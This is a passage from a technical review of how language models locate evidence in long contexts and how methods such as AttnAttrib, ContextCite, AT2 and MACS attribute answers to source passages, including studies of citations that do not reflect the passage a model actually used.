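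Looking up the question's words also fails when the evidence forms a chain. In one task, a statement gives a variable a value, and later statements copy it from one variable to the next. The question asks which variables have the value, and it shares a token only with the first statement. The 2,048 tokens that the heads picked out never included all five statements of a chain. When the researchers added the missing statements in documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama's score rose from 35.8 to 98.8, so it could evidently follow the chain once it had all the statements.

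Normal reading is less limited, because each token's vector can take in information from earlier statements. Llama scored 96.0 on the same task when given the full text of 32,000 tokens, so it must have reached the later statements in some way that a simple lookup of the question's words does not provide.

### Evidence that shares no words with the question

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find evidence when they cannot match words. The benchmark hides a sentence in a long text and asks about it in different words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

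In the original study, 10 of the 12 models had lost half of their short-text performance at 32,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts*. Newer results for small models are no better. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% on a question-answering task without NoLiMa's restriction on wording.

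Length and wording both contribute to these losses. The same study raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% by adjusting how the model encodes positions, without changing the text.

Oskin directly compared the two ways of asking. He hid a seven-digit code under a key word in a long document, along with three decoys in the same format. The question either used the key word or described what it named without sharing any content word with the passage, much like asking about "the pet" when the passage says "cat". The table gives the percentage of codes each model read correctly. The long range is 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models.

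| Question and distance to the code | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95.1 | 88.9 | 98.8 |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63.0 | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | – | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Description, long range | 7–11 | 9–16 | 0 |
| Exact key word, long range | 88.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

Each long-range cell gives two figures, for prompts with and without a worked example. The example matters more at close range. When the description was 3,000 tokens from the code, Llama-3.1-8B read 60.5% of the codes with an example and 8.6% without. Llama-3.1-8B's exact-word figure comes from only 16 questions, and the surrounding text differed between its short-range and long-range tests. Neither problem affects the results for the 70B model, which show the sharpest contrast.

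The models had the knowledge to connect the description with the word. When Oskin had them first write down the name of the thing described, Mistral's long-range score rose from 9 of 81 to 56 of 81, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. The model can thus supply the missing word and use it to find the passage. In that case, the important match is between the model's notes and the context, and an explanation that compares only the question with the context would miss it.

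Oskin also found that copying does not depend on matching words alone. He examined the attention heads in Mistral-7B that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word as the model reads novels. They attend more strongly to an occurrence when several of the words before it also match. But in about a tenth of the cases where their attention yielded a prediction of the next word, that prediction was right and a rule that picked the longest matching run of words was wrong. In nearly four fifths of those cases, the word just before the occurrence they chose differed from the word just before the current one. After "to pay the", for example, the heads copied "coach" from "to tell the coach", a phrase in the same scene. He did not switch these heads off, so their effect on the model's predictions remains untested.

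### How token-matching heads can succeed on NoLiMa

Going by Oskin's results, heads that match tokens should fail on NoLiMa, but Ma and colleagues' 16 heads did fairly well. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's scores when it read the whole document, and when it read only the 2,048 tokens chosen by its heads or by BM25, a word-based search method. The last three rows compare how often the chosen tokens included the hidden sentence with the share of the document they made up.

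| | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, whole document | 31.7 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| Score, BM25 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score, 16 heads | 34.8 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| Score, best two heads | 16.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Sentence found by 16 heads (%) | 73.1 | 35.5 | 7.9 |
| Sentence found by best two heads (%) | 36.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Share of the document chosen (%) | 25 | 6 | 2 |

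Part of the explanation is that the model rereads what the heads select. Rereading brings a distant sentence close to the question, where Oskin's models could also use descriptions. Oskin tried to bring the right passage closer too, but the attempt failed, with none of 27 codes read. However, he inserted the passage's stored vectors several thousand tokens before the question and kept the three decoys.

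The heads still have to find the sentence, and in the longest documents the two best heads do this little better than chance. Both are in layer 2, where a token's vector presumably still represents little more than the word itself. The full set includes heads as deep as layer 27. At that depth, the vector of "Semper Opera House" could well contain information about Dresden, which would allow the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed. The figures of 0.195 and 8.99% are averages over the 16 heads, so they do not imply that every head responds only to identical words.

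This explanation is plausible but untested. Ma and colleagues did not measure which heads found the NoLiMa sentences, and their masking test used other tasks. Masking the layer-2 heads and the deeper ones separately on NoLiMa would show whether the model uses different heads when no words match.

The two studies agree about long documents. At 128,000 tokens, the 16 heads found only 7.9% of the sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B answered almost nothing when it read the document normally. Models of this size therefore almost always need a shared word to find a single distant fact, unless they first produce the word themselves. All the experiments on models' internals used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 may depend less on wording.

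### Needed on average, but for which answer?

The masking tests show that models need these heads on average, but not that the answer to a given question depended on the token a head attended to most.

With its 16 heads masked, Llama kept about two thirds of its score and could still answer many of the questions. Backup heads may have taken over, as Wang and colleagues observed in GPT-2. Masking also removes all 16 heads at every position at once, so a lost answer could have depended on any of them, at any word.

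A head may also use many tokens at once. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, had Qwen3-8B count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, its 32 most relevant heads spread their attention over most of the records. Switching them off changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. The record with the most attention was only one of several that the count depended on. When the model listed the records first, some heads attended mainly to whichever record came next, so the top token changed from one step to the next.

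A model can attend to the right evidence without using it. In *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B had to trace a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, its accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Yet at most steps, the correct link was still among the 5% that received the most attention from the model's retrieval heads. In a list of 1,000 links, the top 5% could mean 50th place, and the correct link's share of attention had fallen steeply. Even so, a reader who saw the correct link highlighted would often have been wrong to conclude that the model had followed it.

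Sometimes a head's attention does fit an individual answer. Wu and colleagues report that when a model copied irrelevant text, its retrieval heads were active but attending to the wrong part of the document. When the model made something up, the heads attended mainly to the first token, an attention sink. These observations resemble the "lectures" error in BERT and have the same weakness, because the researchers did not redirect the heads to see whether the answer changed.

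In one experiment, Oskin came closer to testing a particular match by hiding the passage containing the code from Mistral-7B until a chosen point in the question. With three decoys present, the model retrieved 75 of 81 codes when the passage became visible just before the question's key word, and none when it became visible just after. In a smaller test without decoys, it retrieved half of the codes even when the passage became visible only as the model began to answer. The match at the key word seems to matter most when the model must choose between similar passages. But Oskin hid and revealed whole passages, so the result does not show which word in the passage the model matched with the key word.

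## Can attention point to the source of an answer?

An attention head can attend to the right passage even when the model doesn't use that passage, but one well-chosen head might still identify the source of most answers. Basu and colleagues searched three open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3) for the components that carry an answer from the context to the output, then used a single attention head to cite the source.

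### Controlling where the answer comes from

The search requires examples in which the source of the answer is certain. Basu and colleagues took 1,000 factual questions, had a larger Llama model write a passage for each, and changed the answer in each passage in two ways.

For one set, they replaced the answer with a similar one, for example putting the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must have taken this from the passage. For the other set, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. A model that still answers "Seattle" must have learned this in training.

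The second set covers answering from memory only when the passage contains no usable answer, which leaves the model little else to draw on. A model that answers from memory even when the passage contains a usable answer may work differently.

Basu and colleagues then used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on the output. Each example has a corrupted counterpart about something else, such as Big Sur being in California. They copied the output of one component (an attention head, a whole attention layer or a feed-forward network) at the last position from the corrupted run into the normal run. They then reset all later components to their normal values, so that the change could affect the output only directly, and recorded the probability $P_g(a_i)$ that the model gave to its original answer $a_i$.

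The score of component $g$ over $N$ examples is

$$\text{score}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - P_g(a_i)\big).$$

A score near 1 means the model can hardly produce its answer without that component. To build the circuit, the researchers ranked the components and added them one at a time until their joint score passed a threshold.

Because of the reset, this search picks out heads that write the answer to the output and misses earlier heads that work only through them. It would probably miss a head that matches "Space Needle" in the question with "Space Needle" in the passage. Basu and colleagues also looked for components that feed into the circuit, but found no use for them in citing sources and left them for future work.

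### A small circuit for context, a larger one for memory

For answers from the passage, about 10 heads, or 4 to 5 whole attention layers, were enough for a joint score above 0.95. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads, or more than 15 layers, to reach a relatively high score. Feed-forward networks mattered more for answers from memory in all three models, although in Llama-3-8B the last feed-forward network alone scored 0.9 for answers from the passage.

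Basu and colleagues conclude that the models use different circuits for answers from the passage and answers from memory, with little overlap. The separation is less complete in their published lists. Of the 14 heads listed for answers from the passage, 3 also appear in the memory list for Vicuna, 4 for Phi-3 and 6 for Llama-3-8B. Llama's memory list has 83 of the model's 1,024 heads, so chance alone would produce about one shared head.

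The context circuit does matter beyond the artificial examples. NQ-Swap pairs real search questions with passages in which the correct answer has been replaced with another. Removing the circuit's direct connections to the output lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 84% to 12%, while removing a random circuit lowered it less.

### Reading the source from one head

Within the context circuit, some heads spread their attention widely and others concentrated it on a few tokens. Basu and colleagues measured this with entropy. If $a_t$ is the share of a head's attention to the context that goes to token $t$, the entropy is

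$$H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t .$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, and one that splits it 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens has an entropy of 0.33. In each model, the researchers found a few low-entropy heads that attended mostly to the answer in the passage.

Their citation method, AttnAttrib, uses one such head:

1. For each answer token the model writes, read the head's attention weights over the context.
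2. Find the sentence that contains the highest weight, and store it with that weight.
3. When the answer is complete, sort the stored sentences by weight and return the top $k$.

This needs no extra run of the model. Like the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues, the chosen head links the answer to its source but does not show how the model matched the question with that source.

Basu and colleagues compared AttnAttrib with four alternatives. Two prompt the model to name its source, one along with the answer and the other in a second step. The third picks the sentence whose vector is most similar to the answer's, and the fourth picks the span containing the token with the largest gradient. AttnAttrib agreed best with the annotated source on Natural Questions (real search questions with Wikipedia passages), NQ-Swap and the simpler HotpotQA questions. On HotpotQA, its F1 score was about 20%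 higher than the alternatives'.

Agreement was lower for questions that combine several pieces of information. Llama-3-8B's F1 fell from 0.59 for questions with one reasoning step to 0.43 for those with five, and Vicuna's fell from 0.57 to 0.36. For comparison questions with a yes/no answer, F1 was only 0.14, but it rose to 0.48 when the researchers asked the model to include supporting words from the passage in its answer. This makes sense if the head finds words that the model is copying, because a bare "yes" has no counterpart in the passage, even if the model used the passage to reach it.

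### Agreement with annotators and the effect of removal

These scores measure agreement with a marked source, so they are evidence of plausibility. In extractive question answering, the marked source nearly always contains the answer, so a rule that returns the sentence containing the answer would also score well, as it did on SQuAD in *ExpMRC*. Basu and colleagues did not include that rule as a baseline. They show two examples in which the answer occurs several times and the head picks the right occurrence, but they did not delete that occurrence to see whether the model depended on it.

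They ran a deletion test only on longer outputs. For 1,000 news articles and 1,000 search questions, they asked the model to answer in whole sentences from the text. They then removed the cited sentences and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the response $R$:

$$\left|\frac{\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C_{\text{removed}})}{\log p(R \mid C_{\text{removed}})}\right| .$$

AttnAttrib produced larger changes than the other methods. In one example, the model traced the phrase "Bob's your uncle" to the appointment of a prime minister's nephew. Without the cited text, the model no longer mentioned the nephew.

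This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with annotators, but it is easy to obtain in this task because removing a sentence that the model is copying will almost certainly make the copy less likely. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. A log-probability that falls from −10 to −20 gives a score of 0.5, while one that rises from −20 to −10 gives 1, so a citation whose removal makes the response more likely can score higher than one whose removal makes it less likely.

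Samyadeep Basu also worked on *MultAttnAttrib* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a successor for documents with images. It uses 90 labelled examples to select eight heads, favouring those whose attention to the evidence's position falls the most when the evidence is replaced with material of the same size from another document. In Qwen3-VL, a model with 30 billion parameters, this method achieved an F1 of 0.776 when the evidence was an image, compared with 0.712 for selecting heads by how strongly they attend to the evidence. When the evidence was text, the two methods scored nearly the same (0.596 and 0.595), and asking the model to cite numbered paragraphs scored higher (0.764).

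The replacement shows that these heads respond to the content of the evidence, not just its position. However, the score is based on the change in attention and doesn't take the answer into account. The method also takes the answer as given. In one test, Tran and colleagues used answers written by human annotators, so the citations could not have explained how the model arrived at them. They claim only that the method locates evidence, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully account for how a model generates its answer.

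### Where the head attends when the answer comes from memory

The most important result for faithfulness is that when a dash replaced the answer in the passage and the model answered from memory, Basu and colleagues found that the head they used for citations still attended strongly to the dash's position. For a model that answers "Seattle", AttnAttrib would cite the sentence that places the Space Needle in "—".

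This citation gives the wrong source for "Seattle", because the passage doesn't contain the word. The error is easy to spot here. But if a passage contained the right answer and the model gave it from memory, the head would presumably attend to that answer in the same way, and the citation would look correct.

The researchers also tried two ways of forcing the models to answer from the passage. They first raised the attention to the altered token by multiplying its attention score by 10 before the softmax, in all heads of the three most important attention layers of the context circuit. The models then gave the passage's token as the answer to 92% of the questions.

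Multiplying a token's attention score by 10 is a very strong intervention. If the token has a score of 2 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0, its attention weight rises from 0.7% to almost 100%. The experiment shows that these layers can force a word from the passage into the answer. It doesn't show that they usually determine the answer at their normal strength, and for these questions they evidently didn't before the intervention.

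In the other experiment, Basu and colleagues removed the direct effect of the main feed-forward networks in the memory circuit. They describe this in one place as substituting an average output and in another as setting the output to zero. The models then answered 68% of the questions with the token from the passage.

This result is more revealing because the researchers kept all other components at their original values. The attention weights were therefore the same with and without the intervention when the model produced the first word of its answer. Yet the answer came from memory in one case and from the passage in the other, so this attention pattern cannot show which source the model used.

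The attended position may still contribute to an answer from memory. Basu and colleagues show two Llama-3-8B heads that attend cleanly to the answer in the passage, and one of them also ranks fifth among the heads that matter most for answers from memory. By that head's layer, the dash's hidden state contains information from the words around it and might even represent the missing city, which the head could then pass on. If so, the attended position would contribute to the answer, but a reader would still be wrong to conclude that the passage gives the answer.

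### ContextCite: measuring the effect of sentences directly

*ContextCite* ignores attention and works from deletions alone. For each response it explains, it takes these steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and repeat this $n$ times.
2. Each time, compute the probability $p_i$ of the original response and convert it to log-odds, $y_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$.
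3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remain, and use its weights $w_j$ as attribution scores.

If $v_{ij}$ is 1 when sentence $j$ remains in version $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| .$$

Here $b$ is a constant. The second term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that few sentences matter. Without it, the 32 deletions in the earlier example could not determine weights for 98 sentences, because many sets of weights would fit the results equally well.

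Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat attention, gradients, sentence similarity and leave-one-out. Attention averaged over all heads came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so a good result for raw attention in one model may not hold in another.

If an answer comes from memory, deleting sentences should hardly change its probability, so all the weights should be small. AttnAttrib always returns the sentence with the highest attention, even if the answer comes from memory. However, the deletion method requires at least 32 extra runs of the model for every response.

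### AT2: learning how much each head counts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry designed their later method, AT2, to avoid that cost. It learns from deletions once and then uses only attention. Let $A_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to source $s$ (a token or a sentence), averaged over the tokens of the answer. AT2 scores the source as

$$\tau_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s).$$

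The weight $\theta_{lh}$ expresses how much to rely on that head. With equal weights, this is plain average attention. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has just two heads:

| Sentence | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Average | Score with weights 2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… most common punishments in schools …" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| "… a punishment essay" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

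Average attention ranks the wrong sentence first. If deletions have shown that head 1 is the better guide, the learned weights reverse the order.

To learn the weights, AT2 adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each random deletion and compares this sum with the log-odds of the answer. Training maximises the Pearson correlation between the two across the deletions of each example. It takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as *ContextCite* with 32 deletions would use to explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 needs less computation overall after roughly that number of responses. Once trained, AT2 explains a response in less than half the time of a single run.

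Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on summaries and three question-answering datasets, using 400 examples from each. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as *ContextCite* run with a substantial number of deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Weights learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as weights learned for the specific task.

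In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to models that reason about images, with image regions as the sources. The table shows averages over five kinds of task. LDS is the linear datamodeling score, and the drop is the effect of removing the five highest-scoring regions.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B: LDS | Qwen3-VL-8B: drop | GLM-4.1V-9B: LDS | GLM-4.1V-9B: drop |
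|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

If random scores are all positive, their LDS can be well above zero, because both their sum and the probability of the answer grow with the number of regions that remain. Average attention is therefore only a little better than chance here. Learned weights do as well as AttnLRP and take about a hundredth of the time (0.024 seconds against 2.6 for ten tokens on Qwen). However, Kang and colleagues trained them only on examples that the models had answered correctly, and people often want an explanation because an answer is wrong.

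AT2 has limits that better weights cannot remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't represent interactions between sources, and that attention affects the probabilities of all the possible next words, not only the one the model outputs. Suppose a model could answer either "detention" or "suspension". It computes its attention before the word is selected, so for a one-token answer, AT2 would give the same explanation for either word. *ContextCite* can distinguish the two because it measures the probability of a particular answer.

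The training objective causes a further problem when the model answers from memory. The objective is a correlation, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten, so training doesn't push the scores towards zero when no source affects the answer. AT2 can learn which sentence matters most, but its scores may not show when no sentence matters much.

### Attention that persists across layers

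The Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) requires no training at all. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, assume that an important input token receives strong attention in layer after layer. At each step of the answer, MACS takes the highest attention weight that any head in layer $l$ gives to input token $i$, mixes it with a constant, and multiplies the results across layers:

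$$m_i^{(l)} = \alpha \max_h a_i^{(l,h)} + (1-\alpha), \qquad C_i = \prod_l m_i^{(l)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, each factor is at least 0.2, so a single layer that gives the token no attention doesn't reduce its score to zero. (Before taking the maximum, MACS also spreads any attention to earlier words of the answer evenly over the input, but leaving this out made almost no difference.) Finally, MACS expresses each score in standard deviations from the average.

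The product strongly favours attention that persists across layers. In a model with 32 layers, a token that always gets a maximum weight of 0.5 has a score of $0.6^{32}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. A token that gets a weight of 1 in four layers and nothing in the others has a score of $0.2^{28}$, which is over a trillion times smaller. Yet Basu and colleagues found heads in particular layers that pick out the answer almost on their own, and a link that is decisive but this brief would score poorly. MACS also tracks only the position, so a persistent link can come from different heads that carry different information.

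Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama-3.1-8B on 350 SQuAD 2.0 questions. AtMan, one of the methods they compared it with, changes attention to individual tokens and records the effect on the output. The first column below shows how well each method ranks the tokens of the correct answer above the rest of the passage, where 1 is perfect. The second shows how much more the response changes when the researchers mask the highest-ranked tokens first instead of the lowest-ranked ones.

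| Method | Finding the answer's tokens | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

MACS and AttnLRP score almost the same on the masking test, but MACS is faster. In a separate test on summaries, MACS slowed the model by about a quarter, compared with about half for AttnLRP.

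The first column is generous, because Lan and colleagues computed the score at every step of the response and kept the best one. Someone who doesn't know the right answer could not choose that step. In about 98% of cases, the best step came before the model began to write the answer, which the researchers see as a sign that the model was looking the answer up. That is plausible, but if the response opened with several other words, the highest score would often come before the answer anyway.

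The masking test has the same weakness as Ramnath and colleagues' rationales, because a method can do well just by ranking the answer's own tokens first. The test doesn't show whether MACS also finds the words that led the model to the answer. A more informative test would leave the answer visible and mask only other words.

### When the source is an earlier restatement

In a long conversation, a model often answers from its own earlier summary of a document. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, studied this in customer-service conversations in which a model calls tools, such as a booking database. In one conversation, the model told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. That answer depended on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which the model had combined in an earlier message. Attribution over the whole conversation at once gave its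 highest score to a later message confirming the cancellation, which did not mention insurance eligibility.

Their remedy is to attribute the answer to earlier messages, then attribute each of those messages in turn, until the trail reaches a message from the user or the system prompt (the instructions set before the conversation). If the trail reaches a tool's result, it continues from the message that called the tool. On one of their two datasets, this raised the share of original sources found by average attention and AT2 from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. AT2's learned weights had no consistent advantage over average attention here. With repeated tracing, AT2 recovered the links between messages better for Qwen2.5-7B (an F1 of 62.8 against 55.0) but worse for Llama-3.1-8B (40.3 against 52.5).

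A method that stops at a summary may still be faithful, because the summary may be what the model used, but it doesn't tell the user which document to check. The scores also measure agreement with source trails that language models wrote. On the dataset with the large improvement, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and smaller models supplied the attention weights, so those weights cannot show what GPT-4.1 relied on. Tang and colleagues therefore had two of the smaller models rewrite the conversations themselves and scored the cases in which the original trail was preserved. Repeated tracing still raised the share of sources that average attention found, from 31% to 89% for Llama and from 27% to 91% for Qwen.

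## What can be concluded when tracing a particular answer?

Even when an answer is correctly traced to the original document, the model may not have relied on that document if it could have answered without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives an example from pandas, a data-analysis library for Python. The supplied documentation correctly states that version 1 of the library has a function called "append". If the model already knows this from training, deleting the sentence barely changes the answer, so a method based on deletion will give the sentence a low score, just as it would for an irrelevant sentence.

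### Necessary, sufficient, or already known

The study measures what passages contribute by their effect on accuracy. It compares four conditions: no context, the full context, only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, and everything except those passages. Sufficiency and necessity are then

$$\text{Util} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}.$$

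Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context, 80% with the full context, 70% with only the top passage and 75% without it. Util is 30/40, or 0.75, and RmI is 5/40, or 0.125. The top passage alone provides most of the benefit of the full context, but removing it lowers accuracy by only 5 points because the other passages contain much of the same information.

The result was similar for Qwen3-32B with TracLLM, a method that searches a long context by repeatedly splitting it in half. The three passages that TracLLM ranked highest recovered the whole benefit of the context, yet removing them lost only 44% of it. Some of the other figures look unreliable. All the Llama-3-8B values except those for *TokenShapley* are multiples of an eighth, so the total benefit used as the denominator may have come from a handful of questions. Both measures are averages, so they cannot show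 whether a particular answer needed a passage.

To find out whether attribution scores can separate context from memory, the researchers built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages came from texts they used to fine-tune the models, and three from texts they held back. When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had learned much of the material.

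The researchers kept only the questions that a model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before. They then used scores from TracLLM, TokenShapley, ContextCite and AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out) to predict which collection each passage came from. They labelled a passage as new to the model if its score was relatively high and as already known if it was low. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The AUC was about 0.5 for every method, so a different threshold would not have helped.

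This result is weaker than it sounds because the labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model relied on it. The model could answer all of these questions from memory, so it may have relied on a held-back passage as little as on a familiar one. It could also have read the answer from a familiar passage. A perfect measure of reliance might therefore score 50% on this test. The result does show that a low score should not be taken as a sign that the model already knew the passage's content.

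The study also faults the methods for ranking the passages differently after fine-tuning. But a model that has learned the material may well rely less on the passages, or on different ones, and a faithful method should reflect that.

### Replacing the fact instead of deleting it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, labelled answers by how the model responded to altered passages. They gave six models 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that number throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has used the context, and one that repeats the original has answered from memory.

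When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When they dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model took that absurd date from the context and gave it as its answer.

Among the answers that could be classified, the share from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. These rates depend heavily on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the year moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so a large change partly tests how believable the new fact is.

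Overlooked copies of the number also affect the measured rate. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but not their titles. After they edited the titles too and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer included the false value, a different value given as the true one, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the context, although the model could evidently draw on both the context and what it had learned in training.

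They then tried to predict the labels without editing anything. The best signal compares the model's uncertainty at the disputed token with and without the passages. It is the drop in entropy, which Basu and colleagues computed for attention weights, here computed for the probabilities of the next token:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}.$$

Suppose a model gives two years probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the passages, and 0.98 and 0.02 with the passages. Its entropy falls by only 0.23, from 0.33 to 0.10, which suggests that the answer came from memory. If the model had instead given 50 years equal probability without the passages, its entropy would have fallen by 3.8, which would suggest that the answer came from the context. The table gives the AUC for predicting the labels, averaged over the six models.

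| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed token | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. That is hardly different from its result on the cybersecurity questions.

The 0.79 does not contradict the chance-level results, because the two studies used different labels and different mixtures of questions. The cybersecurity test contained only questions that the model could answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues also included facts that their models did not know, which are much easier to classify. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.776 overall but only 0.651 among the 220 claims that the model could produce without any passages, and the lower figure is the better guide to how well the method works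 when a model can answer from memory. In a separate comparison, overall performance fell from 0.760 to 0.668 when the method had to find the suspicious number by itself.

The signal mostly reflects what the model knows, which poorly predicts whether it uses that knowledge in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the claims from memory, but for 191 of them it still followed the altered passage.

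Hidden states may contain more information about an answer's source than output probabilities do. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes on examples with only one available source. Either the text left out a name that the model could produce from memory, or the text contained a name that the model had failed to produce from memory. The probes distinguished these cases with an F1 of up to 0.96, and a linear probe reached 0.77 to 0.81 on questions where the context contradicted the model's memory.

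Part of this success may come from detecting whether the answer is in the prompt at all. When Brink and colleagues placed the correct answer in an otherwise unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.724 and a more complex probe's to 0.541. When the answer was both stored in the model and given in the passage, the linear probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. That is close to the 191 out of 220 answers (86.8%) that followed altered passages, but the studies used different questions, and this experiment doesn't show which source the model used. Editing the fact in the same examples would provide labels to check the probe against.

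### Why a correct citation may be unfaithful

Many systems have the model cite a passage after each sentence it writes. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also helped produce the sentence. A model that knows the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a passage to cite. It might pick one that states the fact, or one about Berlin's nightlife, just because the word "Berlin" occurs there. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models find such passages by matching tokens. They reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, though according to Abbas and colleagues this figure comes from a condition designed to provoke unfaithful citations.

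Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the underlying test on Qwen2.5-7B. They took four consecutive words from a sentence the model had written, added them to a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

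Citations moved in this way for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia questions, 14.8% on another and 9.1% on a third, but for 2.9% on questions about other web pages. Three search agents, which other researchers had trained from the same model to find correct answers, did no better. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may have been following its instructions, since the cartoon passage now contained part of the claim. If so, the citation correctly identifies matching words but still does not show where the answer came from.

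Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model's internals in *How Do LLMs Cite?* and also found that citing depends on a match. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a document that answered it or a similar sentence about something else. They then patched activations between the two runs and measured whether the model was more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or with a full stop.

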